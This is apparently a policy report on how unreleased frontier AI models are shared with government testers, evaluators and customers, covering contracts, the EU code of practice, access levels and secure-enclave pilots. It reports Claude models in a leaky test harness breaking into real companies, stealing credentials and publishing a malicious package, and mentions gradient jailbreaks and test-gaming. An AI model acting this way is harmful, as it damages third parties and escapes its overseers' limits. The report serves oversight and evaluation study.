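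Running a copy would not be difficult for a large agency. A one-terabyte model fits in the combined memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Serious testing would need more chips, but far fewer than a public service needs.

However, the word comes from Axios' summary of what people recalled from a briefing. It isn't a quotation from the framework, and even a faithful summary could be imprecise on this point. The high-security environment might belong to a cloud company or the developer, or it might be a secure enclave. The access logs don't show which, because a hosted service needs logs too.

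Based on Axios' account, some weights would probably leave the developer's ordinary servers for government testing. The account is much weaker evidence that an agency would hold a copy it could run without the developer's cooperation, and it doesn't show that any developer has delivered such a copy.

### What has come out since August

Later disclosures give more detail about who is doing the testing than about where the weights are. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). If he meant this literally, the NSA wants access to far more than the few closed models that the framework reportedly covers. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't published the framework.

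By October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House. In November, an Associated Press investigation, carried by PBS as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Informal reporting lines are a problem for security as well as independence, because a developer needs to know which official is responsible for its model and who can approve wider access.

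On 20 October, the NSA (2026), CAISSI and other agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced models. The practices focus on AI agents that take harmful actions their users didn't intend, such as getting around network restrictions, breaking into other systems or moving sensitive data somewhere unauthorised. The last of these would presumably include an agent copying its own weights out of a test. The agencies strongly encourage organisations to adopt the practices, but the guidance doesn't set terms between a developer and the government, and it mainly covers escapes by models rather than theft by outsiders.

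On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the testing works more like the preclearance that the executive order disclaims. VandeHei doesn't name the models or explain what rejecting one involved. His report is good reason to doubt that the scheme is purely voluntary, but it doesn't establish how often the government has intervened.

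### Britain's place in the queue

Leading developers voluntarily let UK AISI test their models before release. The reports of its dispute with Washington are about when it gets a model and don't describe the security terms that apply afterward.

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg the next day. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also relied on Politico, so the evidence for the request is Politico's reporting and that one confirmation.

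Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI. In its announcement, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the government to expand access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

A senior US official gave Politico two reasons: the developers were American companies, and the government wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The US government wanted its own defenders to have a head start. Neither reason suggests that UK AISI was likely to leak anything.

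Testing in sequence also takes longer. Suppose the US government used its full 30 days and UK AISI then took 20 business days (28 calendar days), the period that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate. The two tests would take 58 days, instead of the 30 they would take side by side. A developer that didn't want to wait would have to give UK AISI less time.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request. The Straits Times carried a Reuters summary of the report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters had no immediate response from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the original request.

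On 23 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would temporarily run the office that had made the request. As director of national intelligence, Clayton also oversees the NSA, and he leads Trump's task force on "super intelligence". He will therefore have influence over both the main US tester and the office that tried to put Britain second.

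### Are intelligence agencies safe custodians?

The NSA has lost control of dangerous software before. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the agency. In April 2017, it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many organisations hadn't installed it, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread around the world. The public still doesn't know for certain how the group got the tools.

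Critics of government custody can reasonably expect spies to target unreleased models too. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and cyber threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. A stolen model would also be harder to contain than EternalBlue, because Microsoft could patch the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited, but nobody can patch all the software in which a capable model might find flaws. But a terabyte of weights is much harder to smuggle out than a small hacking tool.

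The NSA has cleared staff and classified networks, while AI developers are fairly young companies that run large commercial services. RAND's highest security level requires an isolated network, which is routine in classified work but unusual at a technology company. When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help to break encryption, one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work from the companies, according to VandeHei.

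Neither security clearances nor isolated networks offer complete protection. Edward Snowden, who copied a large number of NSA files in 2013, was a contractor with a security clearance. CSIS notes that even the isolated networks used for classified nuclear weapons work are not immune to cyberattacks, and that the laboratories do a lot of supporting work on less restricted systems. CSIS also suggests that government custody could deter theft, because a state that broke into a nuclear laboratory to steal a commercial model might appear to be spying on nuclear weapons and risk severe retaliation. But the same confusion could turn an ordinary theft into a dangerous crisis.

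Even a very secure agency adds some risk if it holds a copy of the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer has a 1 percent chance of losing the weights to theft in a given year and the agency has a 0.5 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.99 × 0.995), or about 1.5 percent. If the agency deletes its copy after a month, the total falls to about 1.04 percent. Whether the agency deletes its copy on time may therefore matter more than how the NSA's security compares with OpenAI's, which takes up much of the argument.

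### The dispute over secrecy

The executive order classifies the tests but not the framework, which many observers had expected to see. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would receive the details. A White House official told Axios that officials weren't going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

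Keeping parts of the scheme secret is sensible. A public list of the buildings and networks that hold unreleased models would help thieves. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to fall just below the threshold, though the order already allows the government to share its assessments with developers where appropriate.

Because of this secrecy, it was unclear in August whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, and within weeks the question became urgent for Britain. Companies that want early access also don't know whether they can qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says membership of the trusted-partner programme may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but the government has published no criteria for it.

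The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the missing criteria and the NSA's double role. The NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert is positioned to catch mistakes. The federation proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, and that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Their involvement would make the decisions easier to trust, but any centre that needed the weights would be another place they could leak from.

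The government could disclose whether agencies ever receive model weights, how soon they must delete them and who investigates a loss. This would not help attackers if the locations and technical defences stayed secret. The US government already publishes the general rules that its contractors must follow to protect classified information.

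## What security terms bind private evaluators and early-access customers?

Private evaluators and early-access customers mostly follow rules set in a contract with the developer. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as bespoke, "with terms rarely visible to the public". More is public about the surrounding rules, including a European code of practice and security practices that Anthropic wrote after a partner's tests went wrong in 2026.

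### What a contract can ask for, and what enforces it

Developers can borrow most of the terms they need from other industries. Charnock and colleagues list nondisclosure agreements, staff screening, records of who opened which files, and temporary accounts that switch themselves off. Ordinary confidentiality agreements between companies often limit subcontracting too, and require the recipient to delete what it received. It is hard to know how often AI developers use each term, but how well a term works depends largely on who holds the weights:

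| Term | What it guards against | With hosted access | With delivered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondisclosure | Testers passing on what they learn | Developer can sue afterwards | Developer can sue afterwards |
| Named and vetted users | Strangers, or staff with a risky background | Login checks keep others out | Recipient has to keep others out |
| Approved devices and networks | Theft through a poorly protected laptop | The service can refuse other devices | Recipient has to refuse them |
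| Logging | Misuse that nobody notices | Developer keeps its own records | Developer relies on the recipient's records |
| No copying | Extra copies in less secure places | Users never receive the weights | Developer can sue afterwards |
| No subcontracting | Access by firms the developer never vetted | Developer can sue, and may spot unfamiliar logins | Developer can sue afterwards |
| Incident notice | Delay in containing a leak | Developer may notice the problem first | Developer may have no other way to find out |
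| End date | Forgotten accounts and copies | The account stops working | Developer can sue if the recipient carries on |
| Deletion, with proof | Theft long after the project ends | Covers only saved answers and documents | Developer mostly has to take the recipient's word |

The same contract protects a hosted model much better than a delivered one. The requirement to prove deletion is probably the weakest term, because neither a signed certificate nor an inspection can rule out that someone copied the files beforehand.

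A lawsuit can't bring leaked weights back, and it may not cover much of the loss. If an evaluator with $10 million in assets and no insurance leaked a model that cost $200 million to train, the developer could recover at most 5 percent of that, before legal fees. The leaker may also have no contract with the developer. The person who leaked Mistral's model, for example, worked for a customer and may never have signed anything with Mistral.

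A more credible threat is that the developer will stop sharing its models. Evaluators need access to the next model to keep working, and early-access customers want early access again. This gives partners a good reason to be careful, but it also gives evaluators a reason not to annoy the developer.

Technical limits stop people without a valid account but do little to stop someone who misuses one. The group that got into Mythos Preview reportedly relied on the position of a contractor's employee, so a developer's terms with its own suppliers matter as much as its terms with evaluators.

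### A test that was supposed to be sealed

A developer and an evaluator can want the same safeguard and still fail to put it in place. This happened when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that were meant to be offline but had an open internet connection. Anthropic named its partner in those tests as Irregular, a security firm formerly called Pattern Labs, and blamed the connection on "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner".

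In each exercise, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into another machine, and Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where it could look. The three incidents in Anthropic's July account each involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company whose website had the same name. It took login credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. It realised that the company was real but carried on.
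- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

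The incidents did not involve stolen weights. Anthropic reported that Claude didn't copy itself out in any of them, and that the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems.

Anthropic's account doesn't quote the contract, so it isn't clear whether Irregular broke a term or the two companies had never put this requirement in writing. Either way, someone could have caught the mistake by trying to open an outside website from inside the environment. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

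A duty to report incidents would not have helped much, because neither company knew the incidents had happened. The earliest of the three happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until 24 July, a day after it began searching old transcripts. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed the break-ins.

Neither company has publicly treated the episode as a breach of contract. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. An Irregular spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), said the firm was still investigating and looked forward to continuing its work with Anthropic.

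### The rules Anthropic wrote afterwards

On 31 August, Anthropic published practices that it had asked every organisation testing its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to. They are unusually specific:

- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, with a connection only to the model's API, and keep the API keys outside the environment.
- Check this set-up before every evaluation. Before the main runs, have the model itself try to escape, under close human supervision.
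- Make sure that the exercise can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target will often look for other ways to finish the task.
- Give the model instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about its environment ("You do not have internet access").
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

The rule about keys matters for leaks as well as break-ins. Anyone with a working key can use the model, so a model that took a key out of the environment could, in principle, give strangers access to a version with reduced safeguards.

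The rule about wording follows from the incidents. Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it was offline, and Mythos 5 used this to explain away signs that its targets were real. An instruction to stay off the internet would still have made sense after the model found it was connected.

Most of these practices depend on partners keeping their promises, because the environments run on the partners' machines and Anthropic can't easily tell whether a partner checked its settings on a given day. But Anthropic controls the API, and it used that control to pause external cyber evaluations of pre-release models after the incidents. It resumed them with the new practices in place.

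Some early-access customers also use models with reduced safeguards for defensive security work. Anthropic dealt with evaluators first, and at the end of August it was still developing similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5. Those customers presumably already had security terms in their contracts, but a company that uses a model with reduced safeguards every day could do at least as much accidental damage as an evaluator that has it for three weeks.

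### What the EU's code of practice requires

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out what outside evaluators should receive and how developers should protect it. Following the chapter is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It binds the developers that sign it and affects evaluators only through the terms those developers set.

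Its main provisions on outside evaluators cover five things:

| Subject | What a developer that signs agrees to |
|---|---|
| Using outsiders | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or an early search finds nobody suitable |
| Access | Give "adequate access", including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, raw scores, chains of thought and the version "with the fewest safety mitigations" |
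| Time | Allow enough time to do the work well; "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" |
| Evaluators' security | Choose evaluators with "appropriate internal and external information security protocols" who agree to protect any confidential information they need |
| Evaluators' secrets | Not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of test runs "without express permission from the evaluators" |

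The 20 days are an example, not a minimum. Words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" are also vague. Charnock and colleagues tried to define them by suggesting three levels of access: black-box access with minimal information for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a step change or when the launch decision depends on the results. The Commission doesn't have to accept their interpretation.

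The provision on evaluators' security could reduce outside testing. A developer that sets a very high standard might find that no small non-profit meets it, and then launch without an external evaluation. It would have to search for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and justify having none in a report to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules. These requirements make it harder to use security as an excuse, but the developer still makes the first judgement about whose security is good enough.

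The ban on storing test runs conflicts with the usual advice to log everything. The ban protects evaluators' secret questions, but it also means the developer may not see what someone is doing with an evaluator's stolen login. Evaluators can permit some monitoring, or do it themselves, as Anthropic now asks its cyber evaluators to do.

A separate part of the European Commission's code protects unreleased weights. Developers agree to keep "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations" that hold the weights, to encrypt them in storage and in transit, and to set up alerts for copying to devices the developers don't manage. Employees and contractors who might get access to the weights need background checks, and an evaluator's right to adequate access doesn't override that requirement. A developer can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same purpose.

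Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer's security duties last until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The chapter makes no exception for a partner's copy, so a developer that gives weights to an evaluator should be able to say which machines they are on. The duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

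OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the code, and each also has its own safety framework. The 2024 version of Anthropic's framework required the company to document how its models would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic therefore had to have a plan, but the partner's duties depended on the contract. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended RAND's security levels for its more dangerous models. RAND's rules cover every copy, so a partner with weaker security would bring the whole arrangement below the recommended level.

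### What changed when enforcement began

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 percent is €600 million, far more than most evaluators could pay in damages.

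The fines are for breaking the Act, not the code. Signing the code doesn't conclusively prove that a developer complies with the Act, and a developer that hasn't signed can comply in another way. But a developer that didn't know where its weights were would find it hard to argue that it had managed the risk of theft.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission was asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she didn't name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

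In October, Virkkunen said that the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that the AI Office questioned the two companies about the Hugging Face break-in and the Claude incidents after judging the documents they volunteered to be insufficient. But legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, and a request for information does not mean that a fine is imminent.

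If the Commission starts to evaluate unreleased models itself, it will be another outsider that needs access, and its staff and any experts it appoints would need their own security terms.

### Clean teams, clean rooms and a shared standard

Companies in other industries also show outsiders information that could badly damage them if it leaked. For example, two rivals considering a merger may not want to reveal their prices to each other, and competition law may forbid it. They can appoint a "clean team", a small group that sees the sensitive figures and reports only its conclusions. The team may work in a "clean room", a controlled physical or digital space that the documents don't leave.

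Brundage and colleagues want AI developers and auditors to use similar arrangements. Under one of their proposals, only part of the auditing team would see certain information, on the developer's premises and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. For example, an auditor with a staff of ten might send two people to read the developer's security records. Those two would tell the other eight whether the developer's claims were true, but not how its defences work.

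A clean room can keep files from leaving, but people can still remember the secrets they see there, so a clean team limits how many people see them. This limit matters when an evaluator works for several competing developers, because Charnock and colleagues warn that such an evaluator might inadvertently carry know-how from one company to another.

The drawback is that the other eight people can't check the two specialists' work, so they couldn't tell if the specialists misunderstood what they saw or were too easily impressed. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. Even fewer people would then see the material, but the auditors would have to trust the AI system.

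Evaluators have also begun to write their own standards. Conrad Stosz of Transluce and others published one, AEF-1, in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, it sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. They think such standards could save both sides time negotiating. A small evaluator would also find it easier to refuse a bad contract if its competitors had agreed to refuse the same terms.

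### Who decides what an evaluator can publish?

Some evaluators worry that confidentiality terms let developers shape the results. The auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues has contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, though not all of them endorse every claim in it. The paper states that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Outside readers often can't tell whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

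Developers have good reasons for some of these terms. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its safety filters learns how to get around them, and publishing those methods would help attackers. Developers also have some reason to doubt that outsiders will understand their findings. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but can't replace it, because internal teams know their systems much better.

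A term that protects the public from attackers can also protect the developer from embarrassment. Among the risks of giving evaluators more access, Charnock and colleagues mention reputational damage if worrying behaviour by a model becomes public. That would harm the developer, but for everyone else, learning about such behaviour is one of the main reasons to have outside evaluators.

Rules about how evaluators handle a model do little to limit their independence. An evaluator who has to use an approved laptop and a named account can still reach a conclusion the developer dislikes, although small organisations may struggle with the cost of complying. Rules about what evaluators can publish threaten their independence much more, especially when the developer can also refuse them access to its next model.

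A fair contract could let the developer correct factual errors and ask for the removal of specific details that would help an attacker, but give it no say over the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar, in which the public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would see the full version. They also want standardised terms, so that a developer can't simply choose the most obliging auditor.

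Security researchers have long dealt with a similar conflict by agreeing to delay publication instead of letting the company veto it, as the team that extracted part of OpenAI's models did in 2024. Evaluators who find a dangerous weakness in an unreleased model could do the same. A fixed delay is less useful for findings that bear on whether the developer should launch the model at all, since the model may launch before the delay ends.

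Developers that sign the EU's code agree to include any available evaluators' reports in what they send to the AI Office, in a way that leaves the evaluators in control of publication. But this applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so an evaluator that has signed a strict nondisclosure agreement may still be unable to publish.

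## Can a model be tested deeply without handing over a copy?

A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and still let outsiders run nearly every test they could run with a copy. But this doesn't keep the testers' questions private, because whoever runs the machines can read them. A secure enclave, which keeps data encrypted even in memory, could protect both the model and the questions. Google and several partners tried this in 2026 with a fairly small model, but only for questions and answers, not for tests that examine the model's internals.

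### What deep testing needs

An outside test usually consists of asking a model questions and grading its answers. Deeper testing can call for several other things:

- The model's activations. A tester can train a simple classifier on these to detect, for example, whether the model has recognised that it is in a test.
- A way to steer the model by changing its activations as it runs. A tester who weakens the pattern associated with being tested can see whether the model then behaves worse.
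- The exact probability of each token.
- Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples that the tester chooses.
- Prompts that the developer never sees.

Token probabilities help because rare behaviour is hard to find by sampling. Suppose a model, asked for help with making a nerve agent, starts its answer with "Sure" once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who sees only text has to ask about 3,000 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing this once. A tester who also sees token probabilities can ask once and read off the 0.1 percent probability. Token probabilities also make ordinary test scores less noisy, so Charnock and colleagues suggest providing them to partly make up for evaluators' limited time.

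A tester can fine-tune a model to see what it could do if someone removed its safety training. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safeguards. A tester can learn some of this from a reduced-safeguard variant, but the developer makes that variant, so the tester has to trust that the developer removed the safeguards thoroughly.

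### The case against relying on questions and answers

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different strings of 20 words. Testers have to pick the inputs that seem worth trying, so they miss the strange ones.

Gradients help testers find unusual prompts that make a model fail, because a program can follow them towards a failure instead of guessing. These prompts often look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to type. Researchers used gradients to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. They developed the attacks on open models, where they had full access, and then found that they also worked on the closed ones. This supports the case for white-box methods, but it also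 means outsiders can get some of the benefit without seeing inside the closed model.

Casper and colleagues also use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor may worry that a model changes its answers when a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can try many conversations, but can report only that nothing went wrong in those. With access to the model's internal activations, the auditor can check whether a classifier can use them to distinguish the two kinds of user. If it can't, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, which is much stronger evidence that it doesn't adjust its answers to them. The methods are still imperfect, though, and a classifier might fail because the auditor built it badly.

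*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box access because it is the minimum needed for an informative audit, works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The last point matters because a model that misbehaves after a tester has altered its activations may never misbehave for a user, so a deep test can raise false alarms. But when the concern is a dangerous ability nobody has noticed, finding nothing in a deep test is much more reassuring than finding nothing in a black-box test.

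Testers sometimes lack background information rather than access to the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to such information, including training data, code and the developer's own test results. For example, an early version of GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams. Whether that showed general ability depends partly on how many TikZ animals were in the training data, which would have been hard to find out by looking at the model's activations.

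### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels (AL), which cover background information and time as well as access to the model. Each level includes everything in the one before and, in their reading, corresponds to a standard in the EU's code of practice.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to checkpoints and reduced-safeguard variants, with chain of thought and with safety filters on or off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
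| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the tester's data, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, responses of the safety filters | How the developer ran its own tests, settings for the model's tools | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the tester defines, direct access to the filters | Full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

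Many real evaluations have fallen short of even AL1. UK AISI's and Apollo Research's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 each lasted less than a week, which alone was too short to meet AL1. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within reach for frontier companies, since developers have already offered most of its parts at one time or another. For example, OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data and see token probabilities.

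Reportedly, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. Of the arrangements made public since, Goodfire's work on model internals at OpenAI, announced in November 2026, comes closest. The lack of pilots on closed models also limits the argument for AL3, because the evidence that white-box tests find more comes from open models. There is no obvious reason closed models should be different, but they are usually larger, and methods for reading activations don't always scale well.

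### What a developer-hosted service can and can't provide

De facto white-box access covers all the technical parts of AL3 while the weights stay on the developer's servers, but it can't meet every need a tester has:

| What the tester needs | Can a hosted service provide it? | What remains a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and gradients | Yes | In large amounts, they may help a tester to reconstruct weights |
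| Steering | Yes | The service has to accept the tester's code or offer very flexible commands |
| Exact token probabilities | Yes | They can reveal the model's width and its last layer |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | The developer can see the training examples |
| Prompts hidden from the developer | No | The tester has only a promise that nobody will look |
| Proof of which model is answering | No | The tester has only the developer's word |

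By early 2024, OpenAI's customers could already fine-tune GPT-3.5 over an API without receiving its weights. A service flexible enough for any white-box test is harder to build. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors get complete access to a mock version of the model, write their tests on it, and then submit the tests to run on the real one. Auditors could find most of the bugs in a test this way before it ran on the real model.

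A developer offering such a service also has to judge what each request would reveal, because refusing to send out any weights isn't enough to protect them. Casper and colleagues point out that a small sample of weights is probably harmless, while the results of multiplying weights by activations, which sound less sensitive, may let someone work out the weights. If the developer turns down a request, the auditor has no independent body to appeal to. Casper and colleagues suggest that someone should settle such disputes.

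### Why evaluators have secrets too

Test questions often end up in training data. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of roughly half of 31 models. They also cite a 2026 study in which leaked questions raised scores more when the leak was larger and when the model was larger.

The risk already affects how evaluators test closed models. ARC-AGI's creators tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of their abstract reasoning questions instead of the fully private one. Some developers offer certain customers a service that keeps no data, but an evaluator has no clear way to verify this. Nor is there a clear way to verify that a developer is following the EU code's ban on storing test runs without permission.

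The questions themselves may also be dangerous. A government tester's questions about cyberweapons or pathogens could reveal what the government knows and what it is worried about.

Evaluators may even want to hide their methods, so that developers can't cheat on the tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) compares the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer could cheat more easily, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout.

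Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict using sets. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_M is the information that the owner needs from the evaluator. P_E and R_E are the evaluator's equivalents. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem when both of these hold:

- P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅, so the evaluator needs something that the owner wants to hide.
- P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅, so the owner needs something that the evaluator wants to hide.

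An evaluator might need to see the model's activations, which the owner wants to hide. The owner may need to know that the evaluator isn't using a version of the model with reduced safeguards to plan an attack. The simplest way to check is to read the evaluator's questions, which the owner doesn't otherwise need.

There is also a reasonable argument against evaluators keeping their methods secret, because developers know their models best and can't help if everything is hidden from them. After the group now called METR tested one of its models, Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer could give evaluators more information and deeper access instead of watching them work. They are probably right about benchmarks with fixed questions, but in an open-ended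 search for dangerous behaviour, the developer's help may be more useful than secrecy.

A neutral third party could run the test and see both sides' secrets. But it would need the weights, which could then leak from there too, and developers would have to agree on whom to trust.

### How an enclave evaluation works

An enclave is meant to replace the neutral third party with a machine. Suppose two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could use a program that compares the balances, outputs who has more and deletes everything. Both would need to be sure that the machine was running that program and that its owner couldn't look inside.

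The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign statements about itself. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also creates a separate key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Someone who pulled out the memory and read it should find only encrypted data.

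The users then need to know what software is running. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The chip signs a report, called an attestation, that contains all the fingerprints. An evaluator needs to know what the fingerprints should be, so the software should ideally be open source and built in a way that anyone can repeat exactly. The evaluator can then build the same software, or ask someone they trust to do it, and compare fingerprints.

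Trask and colleagues describe a full evaluation in seven steps, using PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator gathers the prompts and the scoring code.
2. One side starts an enclave, usually on rented cloud machines.
3. Both sides request an attestation. They check the signature, compare the fingerprints, and make sure that the report is new by having it include a number they have just chosen.
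4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real material through an encrypted connection. The attestation includes a key that the enclave created when it started, which stops another machine from impersonating it.
6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
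7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side, or sides, they agreed on. It then shuts down.

The code under review may contain trade secrets, so Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out passages, provided that the hidden passages use only operations from an approved list. The list would allow adding two grids of numbers, for instance, but not opening a network connection. The evaluator can't read the hidden code but can be fairly sure that it won't send the prompts anywhere.

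### The 2024 and 2026 pilots

OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI ran the first of these pilots in 2024, using no secret model or data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, instead of one of Anthropic's own. Five rows of a public biology dataset replaced UK AISI's confidential questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, on a machine with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 chip.

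Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest proposing, checking and approving. The evaluator could also see the whole design of the model, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would matter a lot for an unreleased model.

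The 2026 pilots used real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced them on 27 August, and Trask and colleagues set out the details in a technical paper. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single H100 with an Intel processor in Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two evaluators tested it in turn:

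- AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them.
- Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and the set-up was meant to stop Google DeepMind from seeing the prompts or the answers. AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. The pilots show that the arrangement can run, but the paper gives no scores, so they don't show that it produces better results than an ordinary test.

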